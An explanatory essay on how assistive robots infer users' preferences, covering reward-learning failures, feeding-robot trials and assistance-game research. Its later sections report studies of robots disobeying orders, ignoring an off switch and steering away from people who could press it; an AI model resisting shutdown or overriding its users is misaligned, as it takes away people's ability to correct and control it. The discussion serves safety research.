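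These calculations assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve, which is uncertain for a preference-learning robot. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health. If this notion agrees with the patient's records at least 90 percent of the time when they show good health, the observer can still limit the range of B's possible advantage over A. With the second drug, that advantage, measured by the AI's notion of health, lies between −0.64 and 0.82, compared with −0.4 to 0.8 when the observer fully knows the goal. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the records, the range is −1 to 1, and the behaviour gives no information.

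The result applies most directly to outsiders, such as the woman, a care agency that hires out the robot or an inspector who has only its service record. If the robot's reward function is a short list of features and weights, its designers can read "low shelf: 2.2", which would alarm some of them. If it is a large neural network, they may be able to learn little more than the inspector can. Bellot and colleagues hope the limits they identify will encourage designers to build systems whose world models people can examine. Whether designers can read the reward function also affects what anybody could have foreseen, and many philosophers treat foreseeability as a condition of blame.

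Designers can also test the robot in altered conditions instead of waiting for those conditions to arise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem under which an observer can recover an agent's causal model of its environment from behaviour alone, to a known accuracy. The agent must perform nearly as well as possible across a whole family of small interventions. The observer must know the agent's utility function and be able to make unlimited, error-free queries about what it would do under each intervention. The medical example is consistent with this, since a few trials with the second drug would have settled which treatment the AI preferred, but someone would first have had to think of testing that drug.

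### Choosing which conditions to watch

The robot can run the same kind of test on the person. Swapping the cups distinguished a preference for plastic from difficulty reaching a shelf, and Villin and colleagues have a method for choosing which such change to try next. Their program can ask an expert to demonstrate the task in any of a fixed set of environments. It first goes through them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward function. Then it repeatedly picks the environment where it can still learn the most about the parts of the reward function that matter there.

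They prove that the resulting loss has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. The second arises only when the robot later enters an environment outside that set. It comes from what none of the available environments could reveal, so more demonstrations do not reduce it. For example, the woman's robot could rearrange the cupboard every day for a year without learning whether she goes out on the balcony for the air or for the neighbour.

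The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows, and that the expert follows a Boltzmann-style model with a known degree of randomness. If the expert departs from that model, the possible loss grows in proportion to the departure.

In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version of the method that skipped the opening round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in turn did with 100. Oddly, it often chose mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block every goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, which reveals that it values all the other squares equally. The equivalent in a kitchen would be to put every cup out of the woman's reach and see what she does, but unlike the simulated expert, she could go thirsty.

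The usual argument for learning rewards is that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a copied policy. Another experiment by Villin and colleagues bears on this. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments.

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Reward learned in chosen environments, no opening round | 0.13 |
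| Reward learned in each environment in turn | 0.20 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.20 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.24 |

A reward function learned in a single environment (the last row) did worse than plain copying. The tests used small artificial worlds with 20 states, so the exact figures mean little for a household. But most household robots would also learn from a single environment, since they would watch one person in one home.

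### Acting on the average

The robot often can't arrange a second environment. The neighbour has gone, and the robot has to decide this evening whether to take the woman out. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the available strategies into three groups. A third reward function, added to the two from the balcony, shows how the groups differ. Under it, sitting out is worth 3 with the neighbour and 0.5 alone, which again averages 1.

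- *Best case.* The robot adopts any function that fits and hopes it is the right one. Two of the three would have it take her out.
- *Worst case.* The robot looks for the choice that could turn out least badly. Sitting out alone could cost her 1.25, whereas staying in could cost her at most the 1 unit she would have gained outside. So it leaves her indoors.
- *Average.* Sitting out alone is worth 1, 0.5 or −1.25, which averages about 0.08. That is just above zero, so it takes her out.

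Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution. It is hard to decide how much weight to give each reward function, and a slightly different list of functions would have changed the result in the balcony example. They prove that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is not neutral, because it makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour before the robot has observed anything. They instead use a weighting that treats all the relevant policies equally, at least in the environment where the robot made its observations.

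The averaging itself turns out to be easy. Minimising the average loss over all the weighted functions gives the same plan as adopting their average, which they call the **reward centroid**, and they derive a formula for it. For a perfectly rational person, the centroid gives 1 for whatever the person did in each situation she reached and 0 for anything else she could have done there. For a Boltzmann-rational person it is

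r(s, a) = ln [π(a | s) / π(her most common action in s | s)]

For the cups, that is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0 for plastic and ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 for glass. Apart from a constant, this is the function Rawat and Rust gave as an example of one that fits choices perfectly without explaining them, so averaging over every explanation of the woman's behaviour only reproduces that behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations support this. On a grid of 100 squares, an expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that the command for "right" moved the agent left. An agent planning with the centroid repeated the expert's commands as far as it could, even though they now had the opposite effect. Repeating them makes sense only if the expert cared about the actions themselves rather than where they led. In the balcony example, the centroid favours going out because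 the person usually went out.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that one of these centroids can lead to errors in new environments, but argue that it minimises the average error when the robot has no other information. So far, the method works only for small environments whose states a program can list.

Their other paper proposes something more practical for designers, a measure of how bad the remaining ignorance is. For a given body of evidence and a given use, Lazzati and Metelli find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss and call that loss the **uninformativeness** of the evidence for that use. If the robot must either take the woman out or leave her in, and only the three functions fit, the uninformativeness is 1, the loss it risks by leaving her in. The same evidence has an uninformativeness of 0 for predicting how often she would have gone out while the neighbour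 still lived there. A manufacturer could set a threshold and, wherever the figure exceeded it, collect more evidence or keep the robot out of that situation.

But to calculate the figure, the manufacturer has to describe the new situation. It could list a change of shelf height, a slippery floor or a new wheelchair and check each one before selling the robot, but it would probably not list the cat's bowl.

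## What experiments with assistive robots have found

The example of the cat's bowl is invented, but researchers have produced very similar failures in experiments with assistive robots, which help people with daily tasks such as eating, reaching and tidying. Most of these happened in simulation or with student volunteers. Disabled people have also tried assistive robots in cafeterias and in their own homes, but those robots usually had much less to infer.

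### Teaching a robot to spill coffee

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) shows how a robot can learn the opposite of what its teacher meant. In its example, a woman wants a robot arm to carry her coffee upright. She teaches it by steering it with a joystick, but the arm is so hard to control that she always spills at least three-quarters of the cup.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot considers two reward functions. One gives 1 unit for each quarter of the coffee that stays in the cup, and the other gives 1 unit for each quarter that lands on the floor. If the robot assumes that she could have spilled any amount from none to all of the coffee, then by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, her demonstration is 7.4 times as likely with the spilling reward as with the other. After three demonstrations, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of the spilling reward, and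 the robot will tip out her coffee on purpose.

If the robot assumes that her only options were to spill three-quarters of the cup or all of it, the same demonstration is 2.7 times as likely under the reward function for keeping the coffee. Three demonstrations give odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually compares a demonstration with every movement that the robot's joints allow. Jonnavittula and Losey propose comparing it only with movements that the person could almost certainly have made. They prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. Freedman and colleagues had suggested assuming a large set of options, but their reasoning relied on cases in which the person could reach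 the best one. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice looks safer for someone who cannot reach that option because of a disability.

The robot can't wait for the woman to show it the limits of her control, because she is trying to teach it and will avoid her worst attempts. If she can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and her β is 5, there is at most a 29 percent chance that she turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations. The robot therefore has to generate worse attempts itself, by altering the movement she made to include small random errors, use fewer joystick commands, or hold the joystick steadier. These versions would spill more coffee than she did, which suggests that she was trying to keep the cup level.

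Jonnavittula and Losey tested this on ten students at Virginia Tech, using a real robot arm deliberately made hard to control. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. In another task, the students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper. In a third, they had to stack a marker while the program added random disturbances to the arm's motion. The full method came close to the movements the students had wanted to show, and one student called it "the only one I would trust". The standard method learned to repeat the students' errors, and a method that accounted only for random errors also did worse than the full method.

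The result is encouraging, but the students' difficulties came from the joystick and stayed much the same throughout. A disabled person's control may change with fatigue or spasms during a single meal. Jonnavittula and Losey also note that their method needs tuning, possibly for each new environment.

### The spoon behind the head

A robot can also learn the wrong thing from a teacher who makes no mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on comparisons between pairs of movements, using the Boltzmann formula with two options. In place of human teachers, a program with a known reward function produced the movements and labeled the better one in each pair, so the researchers could check whether the robots had learned that function.

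Researchers gave each robot more than 52,000 comparisons. They then tested the learned reward function on new pairs and trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

| Simulated task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

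An engineer who looked only at the first column of figures would have approved all three robots.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. The robot learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have learned to reduce the distance between them. If the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, that difference is 10. At the mouth it is 0, and 20 centimetres behind the mouth it is −20, which the robot scored as better than feeding the person. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and sometimes behind it.

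This repeats the low-shelf mistake. Under the learned reward function, this robot scored 277 points, while a robot that fed the person properly scored 124, so better planning would not have helped.

The other two robots learned different ways to score well. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movements had coincided with slightly higher rewards in training. The scratching robot swung the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

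More accurate predictions didn't reliably fix the problem. In one set of tests, reward functions that predicted 99.5 percent of comparisons correctly led to worse behaviour than others that had less data and predicted 98.5 percent. Missing information did even more damage. When the reward function could not observe the food in a further feeding test, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and it succeeded 4 percent of the time. With the food visible, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. (The 60 percent in the table also comes from a test with everything visible, which suggests that the details of the set-up matter a good deal.)

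Scratching was the hardest task to fix. More data, a larger network, error-free comparisons and full information all failed. Giving the reward function a ready-made signal of whether a scratch had just happened helped greatly. But a designer can only supply such a signal after working out which fact matters, and a user's preferences may depend on facts the designer never considered.

### Movements that make a robot fail

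In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the simulated person behaved normally and the reward function was wrong. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the person moves in an unfamiliar way. A simulated robot had to scratch an itch on a seated person's arm. It trained on the correct reward function, but only the person knew where the itch was, so the robot had to infer the location during the task. It succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with.

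The researchers then trained new simulated people to make the robot fail while still moving naturally. Each of them maximised

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from ordinary movement)

If λ is 0, the person may move in any way that makes the robot fail, but if it is very large, they have to move almost exactly as before. A second network measured the difference between the new movements and the old ones by trying to tell them apart. By repeating the search with many values of λ, He and colleagues could plot how badly the robot did at each level of naturalness.

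They found many failures in the middle of that range, where the second network still accepted between 40 and 80 percent of the movements as ordinary. They also compared the search with people in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, the search found worse failures than either the novices or the researcher did. The researcher found, however, that just extending an arm could send one robot into an unstable spin. Fifteen other volunteers saw little difference in naturalness between the search's movements and the novices'.

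Adding these failures to the robot's training helped. He and colleagues summarised each robot's failures in a single score, on which lower is better.

| Training method | Failure score | Success with ordinary movements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Varied simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learned summary of different people's behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then retrained on the failures found | 0.473 | 100% |

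The two middle rows show existing methods for making robots more robust. Both reduced the robot's success with ordinary movements, and one also gave it a worse failure score than standard training did.

The main weakness is the definition of "natural", which means similar to one simulated person. Someone with a tremor may move in ways that the second network would classify as unnatural, even though she moves like that every day. He et al. suggest using recordings of real people instead. Those recordings would need to include people with the impairments the assistive robot is meant to help with.

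### From one movement to a whole week

Tien and colleagues thought that asking people further questions might prevent some failures, but answering questions takes effort. A robot learns most from a question when the options are very different, so it may keep showing people movements they dislike. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also improves the options as it learns. The researchers simulated 100 users who each ranked 30 sets of movements. On a scale from −1 to 1, the movements on offer averaged 0.75 with the new method and about 0 with a method that chose only the most informative questions. The two methods learned users' preferences about equally well when there were eight features to learn. In tests with a real arm that handed people a marker, a cup or a spoon,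 users found the new method easier and more intuitive.

Other robots infer preferences without asking. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, simulated feeding, drinking and bed bathing. While the robot learned each task, it also estimated how much the simulated user minded spills, accidental contact and excessive force. Estimating these preferences raised the success rate and the user's reward, but the researchers had given the robot the list of things a user might mind.

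*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which a language model plays a person with a personality, preferences and habits. Each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the person chooses an activity, such as cleaning, and divides it into tasks. The robot watches the first task, guesses the others and helps without being asked. At the end of the day, it receives feedback, updates a written profile of the person and retrains the programs it uses to judge which kinds of help suit them.

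After five days with one person in one home, the robot scored 0.505 out of 1. The score drops both when the robot fails to give needed help and when it gives help nobody needed. At 0.505, a robot that offered the right number of tasks would have got about half of them wrong. When three people took turns over nine days, the score was 0.439 in a single home and 0.344 across three homes.

Telling people apart mattered in the shared home, where removing the part of the system that learned each person's traits lowered the score from 0.439 to 0.239. Experience carried over better to a new home than to a new person. A robot that had already worked with someone in four homes scored 0.465 in a fifth, compared with 0.269 for a robot with no experience. One that had worked with three people scored 0.343 with a fourth, compared with 0.258 without that experience. A robot's experience would therefore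 be more useful to a person who moves house than to a care agency that wants to pass the robot from one client to the next.

Ma and colleagues also tested the system on six volunteers. The robot did about as well as it had with simulated people, both on the volunteers' recorded plans for five days and when they typed in their choices as they went along. But none of the tests put a physical robot in anyone's home. The robot and the simulated people ran on language models from the same family, which may have made the simulated people easier to predict. Scores fell somewhat when the researchers gave the robot a different model, although that model was also smaller.

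### Sharing control with a general model

Some newer robots use a **vision-language-action model**, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces the robot's movements. It learns from large collections of images, text and robot recordings, and can attempt tasks that nobody programmed individually. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined one such model, π0.5, with **shared autonomy**, in which a person steers a robot while the robot works out the goal and helps reach it.

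The user tells the arm what to do, and the model moves it towards the object. When the arm is about to grasp or release something, it hands control to the user, who guides it with a joystick. The user can also take over at any other time. Even then, the model helps by treating the joystick command as evidence about the movement that the user wants:

P(movement | command) ∝ P(command | movement) · P(movement)

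The last term is the model's own view of which movements are likely. A setting determines how much weight the command gets against it.

Seventeen able-bodied novices used a real robot arm to rearrange a table to match a photograph. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and put a pen and a tube of toothpaste in separate cups. The robot did not see the photograph.

| Control | Share of the five jobs completed | Average time |
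|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 306 seconds |
| Model with spoken commands alone | 13.7% | Reached the seven-minute limit |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 325 seconds |

Assistron's users were active for only 56.5 percent of the time, or about 183 seconds, and reported much less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone. But they trusted Assistron less, with some reason, because the model sometimes misinterpreted the situation. In one run, it lost sight of the red cup while holding the pen and tried to drop the pen in the wrong place. In another, it stayed at the open drawer after the user had told it to put the grape inside, and the user had to steer it away.

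Assistron saved the most time for people who were slow with the joystick. Disabled users might therefore benefit more than these volunteers did, but Song and colleagues have yet to test this. They also warn that the user's correction may conflict with the movements the model predicts. This could be a particular problem for someone who does a task in her own unusual way.

### When there is no reward function to read

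Tien and colleagues could find out why the spoon went behind the head because their robot had a separate reward function. They could use it to score any movement and measure which inputs raised or lowered the score. This took some analysis even though their network was small, but they knew which part of the system to examine.

A model such as π0.5 turns images and words directly into movements. If it has learned that a woman likes plastic cups, no line in the program records that preference, and the same numbers that encode it may also help to control the robot's elbow. If the robot then brings her a glass, an engineer can't look up whether it inferred that she likes glass, misunderstood her request or picked the glass because it was easier to grip.

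Designers who have no reward function to read may be little better at predicting the robot's behaviour than Bellot and colleagues' outside observer. Repairs also become less precise. An engineer can delete a reward function's weight on the low shelf and know what has changed. To correct a general model, the engineer would have to give it new instructions, restrict it or train it further, then test what else had changed. Song and colleagues left π0.5 unchanged, partly because further training on a few tasks can make a model lose some of its general abilities.

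On the other hand, a robot with a general model would probably know that people don't drink from a cat's bowl. General models learn from human writing many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think robots need. Because these assumptions are mostly about people in general, they give the robot a sensible first guess about a stranger but may mislead it about a woman whose reasons for choosing plastic are unusual.

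Designers can recover some transparency by making a model state its guesses. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to list several goals a person might have, with a probability for each. If the person picks up a second plate, for instance, the model raises the probability of goals that need two plates. Training rewards the model for guesses that are plausible and that make the person's actions likely, so nobody has to record what the person was thinking. A separate planner then uses the guesses to decide how to help.

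In simulated household tasks, the best version sped up the work by 19.1 percent. When it could make only one guess at a time, the gain fell to 10.3 percent because it committed to a guess too early. Twelve participants from Johns Hopkins University then took the person's role in the simulation. The trained model sped up their work by 19.7 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same model before training.

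An engineer can learn something useful from MindZero's guesses because the planner acts on them, whereas an explanation that a model produces after choosing its action might have little to do with the choice. COOPERA's written profile falls somewhere between the two, since anyone can read it but separately trained networks make the final choice of tasks. MindZero's guesses are about goals, such as which objects belong on the table. They don't include how much the person would mind a spill or whether she would rather lay the table herself.

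### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Disabled people have been using experimental feeding robots at home for years. Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments, had two sessions a day with the robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). Some feeding robots do not infer what the user wants. Obi, for example, scoops food along a fixed path regardless of who is eating. Five men with limited use of their arms, all residents of a care home in Virginia, tried it for *Kiri-Spoon* (2025).

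In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a more capable arm outside the laboratory. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), six people with motor impairments used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them, Jonathan Ko, who also helped with the research, then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

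ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent for the first of these studies. In Ko's home, the surroundings caused the difficulties, since he also ate in bed and in low light. The researchers say that a heavy robot can tip over a table and that poor lighting can interfere with facial recognition. These problems concern what the robot can do, and would remain even if it inferred exactly what Ko wanted.

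A system called FEAST gives preferences a larger role. Users say or type how they want the robot to feed them, and a general language model turns this into changes to a behaviour tree, a structured plan of the robot's steps that an engineer can check. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes how FEAST's developers consulted 21 disabled people and then ran a five-day trial at home with two community researchers.

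*WAFFLE* (2025) comes closer to inferring preferences from behaviour, using wearable sensors to estimate when someone is ready for the next bite. In early tests with 15 people, participants opened their mouths while the arm was still on its way, which made it stop. They were getting ready to eat, but the program responded as if they wanted it to wait. The researchers changed the system before trying it in the homes of two people with motor impairments, who ate six bites in a row alone and another six in company.

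In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), ten adults with severe physical impairments worked with a mobile robot in a mock kitchen. The robot had to learn from their own words how fast to move, how close to come and how often to tell them what it was doing. It drove itself, but a hidden operator controlled its arm, so the study could examine how well the robot learned these preferences but not how an autonomous arm would have acted on them.

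### How much autonomy do users want?

Feeding someone involves uncertain conditions and varied preferences, so an autonomous robot will sometimes make mistakes. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, therefore studied how much autonomy people with mobility impairments want a feeding robot to have. Research on these robots has repeatedly found that users do not always prefer full autonomy. Dennler and colleagues also cite evidence that people can experience fully autonomous physical help as a loss of control over their own lives.

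*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) cites research in which people with motor impairments wanted more privacy and time alone, which a robot could give them by replacing some visits from a carer. They tended to welcome robots designed with their particular needs in mind, especially if there was enough oversight for them to feel secure. In the paper's own experiment, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues gave 24 people with limited use of their arms a robot that adjusted which movements their input controlled as the task went on. The participants completed 81 trials using three kinds of input device, reflecting how much their abilities differed.

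Keeping control takes effort, though, as Assistron's volunteers found with the joystick. Someone who can barely move her hand may be glad to let the robot do more, but she may also find it harder to push away a spoon that arrives at the wrong moment. *WAFFLE* lets each user set how assertive the robot should be, which partly avoids making that choice for her.

A robot could instead try to infer how much autonomy she wants, but her behaviour would be as ambiguous as the ten mornings of plastic cups. If she seldom corrects it, she may be happy with what it does, or she may find correcting it tiring.

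### Laboratory failures and real accidents

The dangerous failures in these experiments all happened in simulation, including the spoon behind the head and the scratching arm that spun out of control. With real people, the failures were minor: one robot learned to tilt a cup, another tried to drop a pen in the wrong place, and a third stopped on its way to an open mouth. None of these failures is a documented case of a robot injuring someone because it inferred the wrong preference.

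The experiments don't rule out such accidents either. The researchers were measuring learning, comfort or success, not counting injuries, and they often supervised closely. An occupational therapist, for example, watched over the care-home residents as they ate. The trials with disabled users were also small and short. *WAFFLE* came closest to testing an autonomous robot that acts on its inferences about disabled users at home, but it involved only two people and a handful of bites. A robot that learns someone's habits over months will encounter many more unusual situations.

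Even a careful accident report might miss the cause of an injury. If a feeding robot hits someone's teeth, it may have misjudged the distance, or it may have moved accurately after wrongly inferring that the person was ready for another bite. The injury could look the same in both cases, so investigators would need a record of what the robot had inferred at that moment. A general model that goes straight from images to movements may never have produced one.

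## Whether a robot that is unsure and defers avoids the problem

If the robot had held up the cat's bowl and waited, the woman would have said no. The best reply to the difficulties so far is that a robot may be unable to work out what she wants from her behaviour, but if it treats its conclusions as uncertain, it can ask, wait or let her stop it before it does any harm.

Researchers study this reply with a formal model, the **assistance game**, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function she might have. Because of the shared reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to add either as a separate goal. The model is a mathematical version of Russell's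 principles.

### What deferring is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple assistance game. The robot has a possible action to take. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot could clear the woman's bedside table. There is a 70 percent chance that she would like this, which would be worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that she needs her phone within reach, in which case clearing the table would be worth −20.

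| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clears the table | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Waits for her decision, and she always judges correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |
| Waits for her decision, and she errs one time in five | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.4 |

Waiting is valuable because she stops the robot mainly when stopping is better. A power cut that stopped it at random 30 percent of the time would not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both the good and the harmful case. The same reasoning underlies the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

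Waiting is still better than clearing the table right away if she makes mistakes, as long as she doesn't make too many. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is the higher value until e reaches about 46 percent. The comparison also depends on how sure the robot is that she wants the table cleared. If she errs one time in five, clearing it without waiting has the higher expected value once the robot is more than 89 percent sure. If she errs two times in five, that threshold falls to 75 percent.

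Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should get less deference. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch. They say this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But the calculation treats a slip of the hand the same as poor judgement. If a tremor makes the woman press the wrong button two times in five, a robot that only counts errors will override her more readily than it would someone with steady hands.

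Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the harmful case is missing

The robot works out all these values from its own list of possible preferences. Suppose the list covers how tidy she likes the room but not what she needs to reach. The robot then expects 10 from clearing the table. It expects only 8 from waiting for the woman who errs one time in five, because she would sometimes stop it for no good reason. So it clears the table. The true expected value of clearing it is still 1, and waiting would have been worth 4.4. If she shouts at the robot to stop, the only explanation its list allows is that she has made a mistake.

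Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot is certain of a person's preferences, waiting is as good as acting only if the person never errs. They left the question of what happens when the robot's model is wrong to later work, and other researchers soon took it up.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to follow them. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of their preferences is right, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

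A missing feature can even make an order impossible to follow. Suppose the robot scores drinks only by the amount of water, at a fixed value per mouthful. A full glass scores highest if that value is positive, and an empty one if it is negative. No reward function the robot considers ranks half a glass above both, so it will never bring half a glass, however often someone asks for it.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally (ten in their simulations) and checks whether a reward function estimated from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions nearly always match. Frequent mismatches therefore suggest that features are missing, and in that case the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to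 follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is more pessimistic. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a **corrigible** system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and scores the −50 as +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. This loses 50 in 5 percent of all games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than anyone can win in a game. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the same error makes the robot score obeying as worse than taking the risky action.

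If engineers instead force the robot to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a route on which nobody can reach the switch, which it then takes because its model predicts that people will sometimes press the switch by mistake. A large reward for being off makes even sound robots shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works only if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its total reward, and fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain.

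Carey also identifies a flaw in the obedience test. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart, such as setting a cup down gently and setting it down hard, may predict every order perfectly yet always do the worse one. The paper recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify. The module should work even if the rest of the program is wrong, and Carey thinks this is feasible within an assistance game.

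Later work explains more precisely why the theorem may not apply to a household. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game follows shutdown requests. Among other things, the person must ask for a shutdown only when one is needed, and the robot must know everything the person has observed. The woman may well have watched the cat drink from the bowl while the robot was charging in another room, in which case the second condition would not be met.

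*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference and access to the off switch separate values, so they don't depend on the robot's doubts about a person's other preferences. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A robot can stop whenever the person tells it to and still do more harm than good while it is running. Stopping can itself be harmful if the robot is halfway through lifting the person out of bed.

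The list might also have a flaw that adding entries cannot fix. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game allows for doubt about which utility function a person has but assumes that she has one. If some of her values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held about values in general, the robot is estimating a utility function that does not exist.

A longer list does help with ordinary omissions. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier experiments with assistance games used around ten possible reward functions or fewer, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. But even a list that long contains only the kinds of goals its designers knew how to describe.

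### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

A robot could instead check how well the reward functions on its list explain the person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this with β, the number in the Boltzmann formula for how reliably a person picks the better option. Engineers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the reward function, while holding the overall size of the rewards constant. The robot infers a high β for a function that explains the person's behaviour. If no function on the list does, her behaviour looks random under all of them, and every β is low. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's **situational confidence**.

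Suppose the woman takes whichever cup is clean, but cleanliness is not on the robot's list. The list includes only the possibilities that one material is better than the other by 1 unit, and β can be 0 or 3. If the plastic cup is the clean one on five mornings out of ten, her choices are about 5,200 times as likely at β = 0 as under either preference at β = 3, so the robot rightly learns nothing about whether she prefers plastic.

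In the first experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list covered efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right answer. Distance from the participants' own bodies was not on the list, and when they tried to keep the cup away from themselves, the robot had low confidence in every reward function.

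A robot has to respond faster when someone pushes its arm mid-task, so the researchers devised a shortcut. The robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. Someone who twists a tilted cup upright may also nudge it towards the table, but a straight downward push would have lowered it just as far with less effort. The extra effort suggests that the person wasn't thinking about the table, so the robot learns little from the push.

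Twelve other volunteers, most with technical backgrounds, tried this method and a standard one with a fixed β. When the robot's list included the feature they were correcting, the two methods did about equally well. When they straightened a tilted cup and the list contained nothing about tilt, the robot with the new method stayed significantly closer to the movement they were trying to teach, and the volunteers reported less unwanted learning. The new method kept the robot from learning something false about the table, but the robot still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

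A robot with the wrong list of things people might care about doesn't always become unsure. From a different starting position, some people's movements kept the cup away from both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps their biggest limitation, because a wrong list can still explain behaviour fairly well, and the robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise. Suppose the plastic cup is the clean one on nine mornings instead of five. The woman's choices are then about 31 times as likely if she prefers plastic, with β = 3, as if she chooses at random. The robot becomes confident of a preference she does not have and treats her one choice of the glass as a mistake.

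Only more varied evidence can expose such a mistake, and a longer list of features requires more of it, because a longer list is more likely to contain something that fits. Milli and colleagues advise adding features, which makes a robot more obedient but also makes it harder to notice that another feature is still missing.

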